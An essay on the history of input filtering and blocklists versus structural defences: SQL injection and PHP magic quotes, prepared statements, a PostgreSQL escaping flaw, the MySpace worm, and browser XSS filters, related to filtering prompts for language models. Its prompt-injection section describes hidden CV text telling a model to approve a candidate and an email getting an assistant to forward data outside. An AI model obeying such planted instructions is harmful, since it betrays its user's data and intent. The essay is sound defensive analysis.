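# Blocklists and Input Sanitization in Software Security, and What Their Record Says About Filtering Prompts

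## How injection works and the two kinds of defence

Injection is an attack in which someone supplies text as data and a program acts on it as an instruction. The best-known form, SQL injection, targets the databases behind websites and is named after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010. A related attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), makes a website deliver the attacker's script to another user's browser. A newer form, prompt injection, emerged in 2022 and targets applications built around large language models.

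Programmers have defended against these attacks in two broad ways. One is to try to recognize hostile text and remove, rewrite or reject it. The other is to build structural defences, which are designs that work without recognizing bad input. They either stop untrusted text from acting as an instruction or leave such instructions too little power to be useful to an attacker. Developers who use language models now face the same choice. Many screen a model's input and output with a classifier, a trained model that scores text for a category such as "contains an injected instruction" and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

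### How the boundary gets lost

For the purposes of injection, an interpreter is any program that reads text and acts on it. A database engine reads a query and fetches records. A browser reads a page's code, displays the page and runs any scripts on it. A language runtime, such as Python's, reads source code and executes it, and a language model, loosely speaking, reads a prompt and follows the instructions in it.

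Trouble starts when a programmer builds the text for an interpreter by joining pieces that different people wrote. Take a shop whose staff look up customers by surname. The programmer has written most of the query in advance and left a gap for the name, with an apostrophe on either side, because SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of plain text begins and ends. For a customer called Smith, the finished query looks like this:

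`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The database returns Smith's record. Then someone looks up O'Malley:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Malley'`

The engine treats the apostrophe in the name as the closing quotation mark. It reads a request for a customer called O, then tries to parse "Malley" as more SQL. "Malley" isn't valid SQL there, so the search fails with an error. The error is accidental, but the database has treated part of a surname as a command, and an attacker could choose the characters after the apostrophe to form a command that the database runs.

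The program starts with the programmer's SQL and the text from the search box as separate strings. Joining them discards the record of which characters came from which source. The database engine receives the combined string and can use only SQL's grammar to determine where text ends and instructions begin.

### Defences that work on the text

The obvious fix is to check what the stranger typed. One way to do this is with a blocklist, a list of known bad patterns to remove or reject while letting everything else through. For example, the shop could refuse any surname that contains an apostrophe, but it would then reject a customer named O'Malley. This would be a false positive, meaning harmless input that a filter flags or blocks.

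Blocklists also miss dangerous inputs, so often that the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the US nonprofit MITRE has an entry for the problem, *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The entry gives two main reasons. The same character can be encoded in many ways, and interpreters differ in which characters they treat as special, so a character that is harmless in most command shells may have a special meaning in one. One example in the entry is a product that stopped users from automatically opening .EXE program files but accepted .LNK shortcut files. Another, more recent, is a text-generation interface for language models whose blocklist left out the backslash that separates folders on Windows, which let attackers delete files. MITRE advises developers to use blocklists only to detect suspicious activity and to rely on another mechanism for protection.

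An allowlist specifies what is permitted and refuses everything else. For example, a site that takes profile pictures can accept only two or three image formats. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, recommends this approach for uploads. An allowlist for surnames is harder to write, because almost any string of characters may be somebody's name. Bogk makes this point in *Doing Right by Neighbor O’Hara*, a mock sermon against careless filtering. Bogk's imaginary neighbour also has a valid home town and birth date that filters might reject. The neighbour lives in Scunthorpe, whose name contains a sequence of letters that some filters block as offensive, and was born on 1 January 1970, a date that many systems store as zero and a careless check might reject as missing.

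Sanitization means changing untrusted input to make it harmless before an interpreter reads it. The shop could delete the apostrophe and search for OMalley, which would avoid this particular error, but the search would find nobody. Some form of sanitization is hard to avoid for some jobs, though. OWASP's *C5* (2018), part of a set of recommendations from a web security foundation, describes sites that have to accept formatted text from their users, where rejecting or escaping all markup would defeat the purpose. These sites have to remove scripts while keeping formatting such as bold type.

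Escaping rewrites the special characters in a text so that a particular interpreter reads them as plain text. In SQL, two apostrophes in a row inside a quoted string stand for one apostrophe, so the program writes `'O''Malley'` and the engine searches for O'Malley. Escaping is easy to mistake for a blocklist because both deal with special characters, but escaping doesn't reject any input or lose any of the text. It also doesn't require guessing whether a name is hostile, because the same rule applies to every input.

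Escaping has to match the place where the text will be read. Doubling an apostrophe is correct in a SQL string, but on a web page it only displays an extra apostrophe, because browsers have their own codes for special characters. A mismatch can also do harm. MITRE gives the example of a program that escapes a username for a web page and then passes the result to a command shell. The web codes end in a semicolon, which a shell treats as the end of one command and the start of another, so the escaping adds the separator that an attacker needs.

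This is why Bogk objects to cleaning text once, on arrival, and trusting it from then on. Whether a character is dangerous depends on where the text is used, and developers can't predict every use when the text comes in. A name that goes into a database today may also go into a web page script that another developer adds next year. Developers therefore have to escape text on the way out, separately for each destination, and in a large program there are many places where they can forget to do so.

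### Defences that work on the design

With parameterization, programmers don't have to remember to escape input or know what an attack looks like. The program sends the database a query with a marked gap and sends the surname separately. The engine treats whatever fills the gap purely as a value, so O'Malley keeps its apostrophe and can't change what the command means. Database software offers this feature as "prepared statements". According to David C, the engine can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever the input is.

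Capability restriction gives code or an agent only the powers its task needs, which limits the damage if an attack gets through. If the shop's search page connects to the database through an account that can only read customer names, an injected command to delete the order history fails, though the attacker may still read the names. An in-process sandbox is meant to restrict whole programs in a similar way, by putting a barrier around untrusted code that runs in the same process as trusted code.

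### Permission and exclusion

The case against blocklists is older than the web. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and justify it by what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A mechanism based on permission tends to fail by refusing legitimate users, who complain, while one based on exclusion tends to fail by letting somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, users will complain within a day if an allowlist of image formats omits a common one, but nobody will complain if a blocklist omits a dangerous file type.

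Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the fewest powers the job requires. Capability restriction is based on this principle, though they used "capability" more narrowly to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a given object. They were writing about access to stored information, well before web forms existed, and they offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Still, the point about silent failure applies almost unchanged to input filters.

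Thirty years later, Marcus Ranum made the same complaint more rudely in the essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, ranked "default permit" first and "enumerating badness" second. Enumerating badness means listing every known bad thing in order to detect or block it. Ranum objected mostly to the size of the list. A typical antivirus package of the time listed 75,000 viruses, and analysts put the number of new threats at 200 to 700 a month, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing those 30 and refusing the rest would be far less work and would also stop viruses nobody had seen yet. For Ranum, the sign of the mistake is a product whose list needs regular updates.

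Ranum had also tried the alternative on an online banking project. The client wanted to divert known attacks away from the site, but Ranum persuaded them to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert all other traffic. Ranum reports that the site held up well. Managers tended to object that nobody could list everything a large company's network legitimately does. Ranum answered that a chief technology officer should have at least a rough idea of what the network does.

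Allowlisting is a reasonable answer for programs on a computer or addresses on a bank's site, where the acceptable items are few and knowable. It is a much weaker answer for free text, because nobody can list every acceptable surname or every acceptable question to an AI assistant. Ranum's criticism of blocklists may still hold for free text, even though the allowlist he recommends can't be written. Databases had another solution in parameterization, which makes surnames safe without anyone having to specify which are acceptable.

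### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

It is much less clear whether language models have a comparable solution. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, explains in the blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) that it was deliberately named after SQL injection because in both cases an application joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The candidate's data has become an instruction, much as O'Malley's last six letters did.

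SQL's grammar separates commands from values, and parameterization enforces that separation. David C argues that a model handles only a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. Research that Willison described in June 2026 found that models distinguished between speakers partly by the style of the text. When the researchers reworded attack text to look less like the style a model associates with a particular role in the conversation, without changing its meaning to a human reader, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

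People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, which can lead to serious mistakes in judging defences. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a document, web page or message that the model treats as an instruction from its user or developer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that the victim is often the model's own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Sources differ on the exact definitions. NIST calls the third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for users who override a developer's instructions, whereas Willison uses "prompt injection" wherever an application joins trusted and untrusted text, whoever wrote the untrusted part. The techniques also overlap, since an attacker can hide a jailbreak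 inside a web page.

Detecting jailbreaks and detecting injections are different jobs for a filter, though. Willison imagines a detector trained on jailbreaks that catches a sly request for a napalm recipe but passes an email asking an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The email contains nothing forbidden. The same request would be ordinary if it came from the assistant's owner, and it is an attack only because a stranger sent it. Bogk's point about the apostrophe applies here to a whole sentence. By contrast, a developer may want to withhold a weapon recipe from almost anyone who asks, so a filter against jailbreaks at least has a subject to look for.

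There is a good case for treating classifiers as blocklists with better pattern-matching, because by default they permit anything they don't recognize. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers keep trying until they find the remaining 1%. NIST warns that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. But a classifier can catch wording that nobody put on a list, and a developer who gives it up has no equivalent of parameterization to switch to. The record in databases, browsers and sandboxes is the best available evidence on whether prompt classifiers belong with the defences that failed.

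## SQL injection: from PHP's magic quotes to prepared statements

SQL injection seems to have become public on Christmas Day 1998, in issue 54 of the online hacker magazine Phrack. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, rain.forest.puppy (1998) mostly described other holes in web server software, but near the end showed how a visitor to a website could attach SQL commands to the site's own query. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* identifies rain.forest.puppy as Jeff Forristal, and eWeek's *an unpleasant anniversary 11 years of sql injection* (2009) repeats the common belief that nobody had publicized the attack before. A colleague of Forristal's had already reported it to Microsoft, which replied that it wasn't a problem.

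Microsoft's web server offered two ways to put database records on a page. With one, based on template files, the server automatically doubled every apostrophe a visitor typed, so O'Malley would have caused no trouble. With the other, a scripting system called ASP, it left apostrophes alone. The templates turned out to be vulnerable anyway, because SQL puts quotation marks around text but not around numbers. Suppose the shop also looks up customers by number:

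`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 42`

The number here isn't enclosed in quotation marks, so the database reads whatever follows it as more SQL. Doubling apostrophes doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need one. Automatic escaping had therefore already failed in the first known article on SQL injection.

rain.forest.puppy advised developers to double the apostrophes in text, to check that numbers really were numbers, and to block access to the database's more powerful built-in procedures. The best option, he wrote, was to stop putting visitors' text into SQL at all and to pass it as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. That is parameterization, recommended from the very start. He had tested only one product, Microsoft SQL Server 6.5, and asked readers whether other databases had the same problem.

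By February 2000 rain forest puppy had a working attack on MySQL, a free database popular with websites. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) describes how he took over the discussion forum of a well-known security website. The forum's programmer had passed nearly all text through an escaping function but had left a few numeric display settings unchecked. Rain forest puppy used one of these to make himself an administrator, which gave him access to some 800 users' scrambled passwords. He says he took only his own and one other, for testing. He also considered whether an attacker could delete a whole table, but the forum's database account didn't have permission to delete tables.

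### Backslashes for beginners

PHP, a programming language that many early websites used, had its own automatic escaping, called magic quotes. The feature is older than the Phrack article. Trachtenberg (2004), in *an old thread on a proposed function for PHP*, dated it to 24 January 1996 and PHP version 1.99a.

In early PHP, magic quotes were a convenience. According to the PHP/FI 2.0 manual, PHP turned every field of a submitted form into a variable that the programmer could use straight away. Many programmers put those variables directly into a database query, where the apostrophe in a name like O'Malley would break the query. With magic quotes on, PHP escaped the apostrophe before the programmer's code ran.

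In its mature form the feature put a backslash in front of every apostrophe, double quotation mark, backslash and null character (a byte with the value zero) that arrived in a form field, a web address or a cookie. MySQL reads a backslash and an apostrophe together as a plain apostrophe. The shop's query became

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O\'Malley'`

and found the right customer, although the programmer had done nothing to make it work.

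PHP's developers later justified the feature in the PHP manual's *Magic Quotes* (2005) as a way to keep beginners' code from being dangerous. They said it reduced the risk of SQL injection but didn't eliminate it, and they recommended turning it off and escaping data only where necessary. PHP still enabled it by default, so the people most likely to depend on it were those who hadn't read this advice.

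### Escaping without knowing the destination

Magic quotes escaped text once, on arrival, which is the practice Bogk objects to, and most of its faults came from that.

Like Microsoft's templates, magic quotes did not protect numbers, and a programmer who had seen the feature handle the name O'Malley correctly might reasonably assume that customer numbers were safe too.

Databases also use different escape characters. The SQL standard is to double the apostrophe, and a database that follows it strictly treats a backslash as an ordinary character. The apostrophe in `'O\'Malley'` would still end the text early, leaving `O\` followed by stray SQL. In the PHP bug report *The sybase module doesn't escape ' characters* (1999), a user complained that PHP escaped text in MySQL's style but not in the style that Sybase, another database, required. A separate PHP setting doubled apostrophes but left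 backslashes alone, which made it wrong for MySQL. The Firebird FAQ's *How to handle quote characters in PHP?* warns that if a visitor types "can't", the program may receive it unchanged, with a doubled apostrophe or with a backslash, depending on two server settings.

Even with MySQL, the backslash was reliable only in some character sets. PHP inserted it without checking which bytes formed a single character. In some East Asian encodings, a character takes two bytes, and the second can have the same value as a backslash. The database could then read PHP's backslash as the second half of a character, leaving the apostrophe unescaped. PHP's general-purpose escaping function did exactly what magic quotes did. The current PHP manual's *SQL Injection* page advises against that function because it works only in a few circumstances, such as MySQL with a single-byte character set.

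Programs often change data after it arrives, and this could undo the escaping. Some values arrive in an encoded form that contains no apostrophes, so PHP had nothing to escape. When the program decoded them, any apostrophes had no backslashes. Databases also remove escaping, correctly. When told to store `'O\'Malley'`, MySQL drops the backslash and keeps the real name. If another page later reads the name and joins it to a second query, the apostrophe is dangerous again, even though it came from the shop's own records. PHP also had a setting that escaped data coming out of databases and files, but it caused other problems. In the PHP bug tracker's *magic quotes too hyperactive* (1998), a user complained about finding backslashes in lines read from an ordinary text file.

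Backslashes also accumulated, as a user explained in February 2000 in request 3441 on the PHP bug tracker, *Magicquotes is not good* (2000). When a page shows a visitor's surname in a form for correction and the visitor submits it again, PHP escapes both the apostrophe and the backslash it added before. O'Malley has one backslash after the first submission, three after the second and seven after the third. Similarly, when careful programmers escaped the text themselves without realizing that PHP had already done it, the database stored the surname with a backslash in it.

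Much of what people type into a website goes into an email, onto another page or into a calculation rather than a database, and there the added backslashes are a mistake. The PHP manual's *Why not to use Magic Quotes* gives the example of a contact form that sends emails full of stray backslashes. Programmers fixed this by calling a function to remove the backslashes, which left the text unprotected if it later went into a query.

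The last weakness was that the main setting was part of the server's configuration. PHP applied it before a program started, so the program couldn't turn it on or off, and on rented web space the programmer often couldn't either. An application that was safe on a test server with magic quotes on could become vulnerable on a live server with them off, even though ordinary searches still worked. A user comment below the manual page warns of this. Programs meant for other people's servers had to check the setting and then add or remove backslashes to match.

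Chris Shiflett argued in PHP Architect's *Magic Quotes* (2005) that these problems made applications less secure than they would have been without magic quotes. Without the feature, the first user named O'Malley causes a database error, which alerts the programmer that the query needs attention. Magic quotes prevent that error, so the programmer never learns to escape anything. A 1998 report in the PHP bug tracker, *simple and double quotation mark*, fits his argument. Two years after the feature was introduced, a puzzled user reported that quotation marks broke a query, but that when the value came from a form, "it works!"

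### A request for placeholders

The user who filed request 3441 also asked for parameterization as a remedy. Perl, another language popular for websites, already offered it, with a question mark in the query as the placeholder for each value, but PHP had nothing comparable.

A week later, a PHP developer closed the request. The developer replied that anyone who disliked magic quotes could leave them off and call the escaping function by hand while building the query, which "makes the distinction of query language and data clear."

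It made the distinction clear to anyone reading the PHP code, but the database still received a single joined string. Programmers also had to remember to escape every value in every query, and to use the right escaping function for their database.

In 2000, MySQL could not receive a query and its values separately, so PHP could only have imitated placeholders by escaping the values inside the database library. That would still have moved the escaping from when the values arrived to when they were used, which would have fixed most of the faults above. PHP got placeholders for MySQL with version 5, in 2004.

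### Why removal took a decade

In June 2002 another user asked for magic quotes to be turned off by default and removed from a future version (PHP bug tracker, request 17758, *magic_quotes_gpc causes more trouble than it helps*, 2002). The first refusal came ten minutes later. Derick Rethans, one of PHP's main developers, agreed that the feature was "a silly thing" but said too many people relied on it.

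A third developer explained why PHP couldn't phase the feature out in the usual way, by printing a warning each time a program called it. Programs didn't call magic quotes. A program that relied on them was missing an escaping step, and PHP couldn't distinguish it from a program that didn't need one. The developer added that most of the people affected didn't know they were relying on anything, because they had never had trouble with quotation marks.

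The user who made the request said that magic quotes gave people "false security" and that removing them safely might take years of work on documentation, books and habits, which was a reason to start. Another participant disagreed about the security, saying that magic quotes did the job they were designed for and that the occasional visible backslash would teach novices something.

Eight PHP developers, including Rethans, met in Paris in November 2005 and decided to remove magic quotes from PHP 6. The new version would not start if the server's settings still mentioned the feature, but PHP 6 was never released. In *Magical Quotes in PHP*, Olson (2008) proposed adding warnings in PHP 5.3 and leaving removal for version 6, and the developers accepted the plan. Version 5.3, released in 2009, deprecated magic quotes but still turned them on by default.

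In November 2010 Kalle Sommer Nielsen asked the developers' mailing list what to do next. Most of those who replied wanted magic quotes removed at once ("Kill it with fire," wrote one). Zeev Suraski, who had been at the Paris meeting, also disliked the feature but guessed that billions of lines of code depended on it. Johannes Schlüter worried that old applications would run exactly as before after the removal, so their owners wouldn't notice that fairly difficult attacks had become trivial.

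Neither Schlüter nor Shiflett offered figures, but their views conflict less than they seem to. Schlüter was right that magic quotes made a badly written query harder to attack if it had quotation marks in the right places. Shiflett was concerned with how the feature affected the programs people later wrote. After fourteen years of hidden protection, a large body of PHP code was unsafe without it.

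The warnings were also of limited use. Convissor (2011), in *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé*, pointed out that PHP 5.3 displayed them only if somebody had explicitly turned magic quotes on, so people who had the feature by default saw no warning. Convissor proposed spreading the removal over several versions with better warnings, but withdrew the plan when the other developers removed magic quotes from PHP 5.4, released in March 2012. The PHP manual of that year credited the feature with having helped a few beginners "blissfully and unknowingly" write more secure code.

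Some of the dependence on magic quotes lasted longer than the feature itself. WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites, had begun adding the backslashes itself, whatever the server's setting. WraithKenny (2011), in *Magic Quoting removal Road Map/Plan*, worried that new developers did not know this.

### How a prepared statement works

With a prepared statement, the shop's programmer writes the query once, with a question mark where the surname will go:

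`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The gap needs no quotation marks, because the surname will travel separately.

The program sends this text to the database before it sends any surname. The database parses it like any other query. It identifies a request to read records, checks that there is a table called customers with a column called surname, and treats the question mark as a placeholder for a single value to compare with that column. It then builds an internal structure, usually a tree, in which the surname column is compared with an empty slot. The programmer's text alone now determines what the query can do, and the database won't parse the query again when the surname arrives.

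The program then sends a second message, which identifies the statement and supplies the value for the slot. This step is called binding. The database puts the eight characters of O'Malley into the slot, runs the search, and returns the records with that surname. The apostrophe has no effect because apostrophes matter only to the parser, and the surname never goes through the parser. If somebody types a SQL command into the search box, the database searches for a customer with that surname and doesn't run the command.

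No software checks whether the surname looks hostile. Customer numbers are safe for the same reason as surnames. If the slot is for a number and the value isn't one, the result is usually an error or a failed match, and the database doesn't run the value as a command in either case. The program also keeps the name exactly as the visitor typed it, so an email to O'Malley has no backslashes in it.

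### What binding leaves open

A slot can hold only a value, not a table name, a column name or a keyword such as the one that sets the sort order, because the database needs the table and column names before it can build the tree. The PHP manual advises programmers to check these parts against a list of permitted values. In the manual's example, a product page lets visitors sort by price, and the program uses descending order if the visitor asked for it and ascending order for any other input. This kind of list, called an allowlist, is easy to write here because the programmer knows every table and column in the database and there are only two sort directions.

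The other main limit of prepared statements is that they protect only the values a programmer binds separately from the query text. PacketStorm's forum software called Perl's `prepare` function, but only after joining visitors' settings to the query, so the database would have parsed anything an attacker added as part of the query. A program can also bind ten values correctly and make this mistake with an eleventh, or bind a surname when storing it and later join the stored surname to a different query. Prepared statements make safe queries easy to write but don't prevent unsafe ones, which helps explain why SQL injection is still common and why Google built query tools that reject joined strings altogether.

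Some database libraries only imitate prepared statements. PHP's PDO library does this for MySQL by default. It accepts the query and the values separately from the programmer, then escapes the values and sends the database a single string. This is far better than magic quotes, because PDO escapes each value when it is used and can apply the right rules for the database. But its safety still depends on escaping every value correctly, which wouldn't be necessary if the database received the values separately.

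A bound value can also have a special meaning to another part of the system. In SQL's pattern-matching operator, LIKE, for instance, a percent sign stands for any run of characters. A visitor who types one into a search that uses LIKE may get more results than the programmer expected, but still can't change the query into a different command.

### When the database's own escaping failed

Many programmers would say that the trouble with magic quotes was that PHP escaped input without regard to the database receiving it, and that escaping is safe if the database's own developers write the function. The developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, gave that advice in 2006. In a guide to a security update, which a user called ljb quoted in a mailing-list thread headed *8.1.4*, they named PHP programs using magic quotes as an example of software at risk. They told programmers to use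 PostgreSQL's own escaping routines instead of homemade ones.

On 13 February 2025 the PostgreSQL project disclosed that four of its escaping functions were unsafe in some uses. According to its advisory, *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), the functions could fail to neutralize quotation marks in text whose bytes don't form valid characters in the expected encoding. An attacker could exploit this if an application put the functions' output into commands for psql, PostgreSQL's terminal program for running SQL. Some of PostgreSQL's command-line utilities had a related fault with certain combinations of character encodings. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10.

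Rapid7, the security company that found the flaw, traces it in *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) to the mistaken assumption that text can't cause an injection once it has passed through PostgreSQL's escaping functions. The escaping function and then psql had to interpret the same bytes, and the way each handled invalid characters made an injection possible. The backslashes that PHP added to East Asian text had failed for a similar reason. This flaw was more serious because psql can also run operating-system commands, so an injection could give an attacker control of the machine as well as the data.

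Rapid7 found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust, whose products let technicians control other people's computers remotely. *Experts discovered PostgreSQL flaw chained with BeyondTrust zeroday in targeted attacks* (Paganini, 2025) reports that attackers had used previously unknown flaws in those products to take over customers' systems, including one belonging to the US Treasury. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, running code through the main BeyondTrust flaw also required the PostgreSQL flaw. This is strong evidence that the intruders relied on both, though it comes from Rapid7's reconstruction of the attack and not from the Treasury's records.

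BeyondTrust had issued a patch in December 2024 that stopped attackers from reaching either flaw through its products, but the escaping functions remained unfixed for everyone else who used them. Rapid7 reported the problem to PostgreSQL on 27 January 2025. The developers confirmed it within two days and released corrected versions 17.3, 16.7, 15.11, 14.16 and 13.19 on 13 February. Every earlier release in those five series was affected.

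## Cross-site scripting: filters on websites and in browsers

Joining text from different sources causes the same problem on web pages as in databases. Suppose the shop's search page repeats whatever a visitor types, so a search for O'Malley brings up "No results for O'Malley". The server builds this page by joining the visitor's text to the shop's HTML, the code that describes a web page. HTML marks headings, images and scripts with tags in angle brackets. If a visitor types a script with its tags and the server doesn't escape the brackets, the browser runs the script as part of the shop's page.

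Visitors who do this attack only themselves, but an attacker may also get a script into a page that somebody else opens. Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading pages on another. But an injected script arrives as part of the shop's page, so the browser gives it the same access as the shop's own scripts. It can read whatever the customer can see there and act in the customer's name. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) gives the example of a script on a bank's site that transfers the user's money to the attacker.

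XSS has three main forms, which differ in how the script reaches the page:

- In reflected XSS, the script is part of the request. The attacker writes a link to the shop's search page with a script as the search term, and the server sends the script back to anyone who follows the link.
- In stored XSS, the attacker leaves the script on the site, for example in a product review, and the server sends it to everyone who reads the review.
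- In DOM-based XSS, the fault is in the page's own scripts. One of them takes text that an attacker can control, such as part of the page's address, and adds it to the page or runs it as code. The server may never handle the text at all.

The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's internal representation of a page. Klein coined the term "DOM-based" in 2005, according to *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* by Stock, Lekies and colleagues. In an earlier study, they had found at least one DOM-based flaw on about 10% of the 5,000 most popular websites.

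### The MySpace worm

MySpace, a social network with 32 million members in 2005, let people decorate their profiles with HTML, so it couldn't escape every angle bracket and filtered the HTML instead. *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*, by the worm's 19-year-old creator, who called himself Samy, describes the filter. MySpace allowed only a few kinds of tag, such as links and images, and blocked script tags. Within the allowed tags, it used a blocklist to remove event handlers (scripts attached to an action such as a click) and other known ways of running code. Granneman's *How to get 1 million MySpace friends* quotes a news report that MySpace also deleted the word "javascript".

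The list was incomplete. Some browsers ran scripts placed in a page's style rules, which normally control colours and layout, and browsers accepted variants of forbidden markup that MySpace hadn't listed. Samy used these gaps to put a script in his profile just after midnight on 4 October 2005. When another member viewed the profile, the script added Samy to that member's friends, wrote "Samy is my hero" on the member's profile and copied itself there.

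Thirteen hours later Samy had added more than 2,500 friends, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. Because every altered profile could infect its own visitors, the total passed a million in less than a day. WhiteHat Security's paper *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007) calls Samy's worm the first major one to spread by XSS.

To make its blocklist complete, MySpace would have needed to know every way to make every browser run a script, including quirks that the browsers' developers may not have intended. A browser is in principle in a better position to block scripts, because it controls what runs.

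### Internet Explorer's filter

A browser filter can also look for reflected XSS by comparing the request with the page the server returns, since the attacker's script appears in both.

Microsoft shipped a filter based on this idea with Internet Explorer 8 in 2008. It searched each outgoing request for patterns typical of an attack. When it found one, it looked for matching text in the returned page and changed a character or so to stop the script from working. To limit false positives, it did this only when the visitor arrived from another site. Its creator, David Ross, wrote that it was "not, and will never be, an XSS panacea."

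Bates and colleagues found that the filter's main weakness was examining the page as raw text, before the browser had parsed it. It therefore had to predict which parts the browser would treat as scripts. It flagged a script inside a text box, although the browser would only display it, and it missed scripts in a character encoding that its patterns couldn't decode. As with PostgreSQL's escaping functions and psql, two pieces of software interpreted the same bytes differently. The filter could have avoided this only by parsing the page in full, which would have roughly doubled the parsing work.

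The filter's edits could also damage sites that had no XSS flaw. Facebook used a style sheet to confine small third-party programs to one part of the page. An attacker could make the filter break that style sheet, and one of these programs could cover the page with a fake login form that appeared at Facebook's real address. Google, YouTube and Blogger had turned off the filter on their sites with a setting that a site can send with each page.

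### How Chrome's XSS Auditor worked

Bates and colleagues built a replacement, the XSS Auditor, which Google turned on by default in Chrome 4 in 2010. The Auditor ran between the HTML parser, which works out a page's structure, and the engine that runs scripts. The browser had therefore already identified the scripts in a page when the Auditor examined it.

The Auditor first checked the page's address and any submitted form data for quotation marks, apostrophes and angle brackets. If it found none, it treated the request as safe and stopped. Otherwise it decoded the request, because browsers replace many special characters in an address with codes. Then, as the parser worked through the page, the Auditor searched the decoded request for each piece of the page that could run code, such as a script, an event handler or the address of an external script. It treated any match as an attack that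 the server had reflected. In the original default mode, it withheld the matching piece from the script engine and let the rest of the page load.

This design was fast as well as more precise. Bates and colleagues found no measurable slowdown, whereas noXSS, a Firefox filter that did its own parsing, added 14% to loading times. They also examined 145 live reflected flaws from a public database and judged that the Auditor was designed to block every attack on 96.5% of them. In the rest, the site put the visitor's text inside its own script. They acknowledged that the sample probably favoured flaws that are easy to find. The 96.5% reflects the Auditor's intended coverage, not the share of attacks it stopped in a test.

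All 145 flaws were reflected XSS, the only form the Auditor was built to handle. It never covered stored XSS, because a script already stored on the server doesn't appear in the request. The design document, *XSS Auditor*, from Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), also excludes DOM-based attacks from the Auditor's scope. In 2014 Stock and colleagues tested the Auditor on 1,602 real DOM-based flaws, and their automatically generated attacks got past it in 73% of cases.

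Many of these attacks succeeded because the Auditor never checked the injected text. It worked inside the HTML parser, but a page's script can pass text straight to the script engine without using the parser. Chrome's developers had also switched the Auditor off for fragments of HTML that scripts add to a page, because checking them was slow. The Auditor's quick initial check could also miss injections, since some need none of the characters it looked for.

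### A second line of defence

Bates and colleagues called browser filters a second line of defence and told web developers not to rely on them, so it would be unfair to treat every such bypass as a broken promise. Chrome's team took the same position in Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* (2017), explaining that they didn't count bypasses as security bugs, because the underlying flaw was in the website. They welcomed reports of bypasses as ordinary bugs and admitted that the Auditor would never cover some rare kinds of reflected XSS. Microsoft was less consistent and classified at least one pure bypass of its own filter as a vulnerability.

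Chrome's position is reasonable for missed attacks, because if the shop has an XSS flaw and the Auditor misses an attack on it, the customer is no worse off than without the filter.

During one week's use of a test version of Chrome, the Auditor removed scripts 2,617 times, or on between three and seven page views in a million (West, 2016, *Intent to Ship*). The figures didn't separate attacks from false positives, so it's hard to tell how often the Auditor helped. Mike West, a Chrome developer, couldn't remember receiving any reports of false positives, and said that most complaints were about attacks the Auditor hadn't caught.

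### Guessing what the server did

On 15 July 2019 another Chrome developer, Thomas Sepez, announced that Google would remove the Auditor. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons, each in a single line:

- There were many known bypasses.
- The Auditor stopped some legitimate sites from working.
- Once it detected a possible attack, there was no good way to respond.
- It leaked information from one site to another.
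- Fixing all the leaks had proved difficult.

The bypasses and the broken sites both occurred because the Auditor had to guess what the program on the server had done to the visitor's text. A browser has the request it sent and the page it received, but no access to the program that produced the page from the request.

The Auditor could not reliably detect whether PHP's magic quotes had added backslashes to a script, which would stop it from matching the one in the request. Bates and colleagues found this so often that they made the Auditor ignore backslashes, zeros and null characters when comparing text (PHP turned a null character into a backslash and a zero). It also ignored accented letters and everything else outside the basic English character set, because servers convert such characters in different ways. These rules covered changes that the programmers already knew about. A script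 that a server altered in some more elaborate way could still run in the browser without matching anything in the request.

The Auditor also couldn't tell whether the server had copied a script from the request or the script had been on the page all along. Bates and colleagues describe a user who put scripts in the pages of a personal wiki, a site whose pages visitors can edit. Whenever the user saved such a page, the browser sent the script to the server and received it back, so the Auditor blocked it. The user reported a false positive, but the wiki had a real flaw that let other websites submit edits in the user's name, so blocking the script was justified. A later version fixed the flaw, yet saving a page looked the same to the browser, and Bates and colleagues could not see how a filter would tell the two versions apart.

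### Editing the page or blocking it

Chrome's developers never settled whether the Auditor should leave out the suspicious script or block the whole page when it found a match.

Editing the page does less harm when the match is a false positive, because most of the page still works. But it also lets an attacker choose which of a site's scripts to disable. If a link to the shop's page contains a copy of one of the shop's own scripts, the Auditor finds the script in both places and leaves it out of the page. The attacker might choose a script that checks input or otherwise protects the page, and the remaining scripts would run without it.

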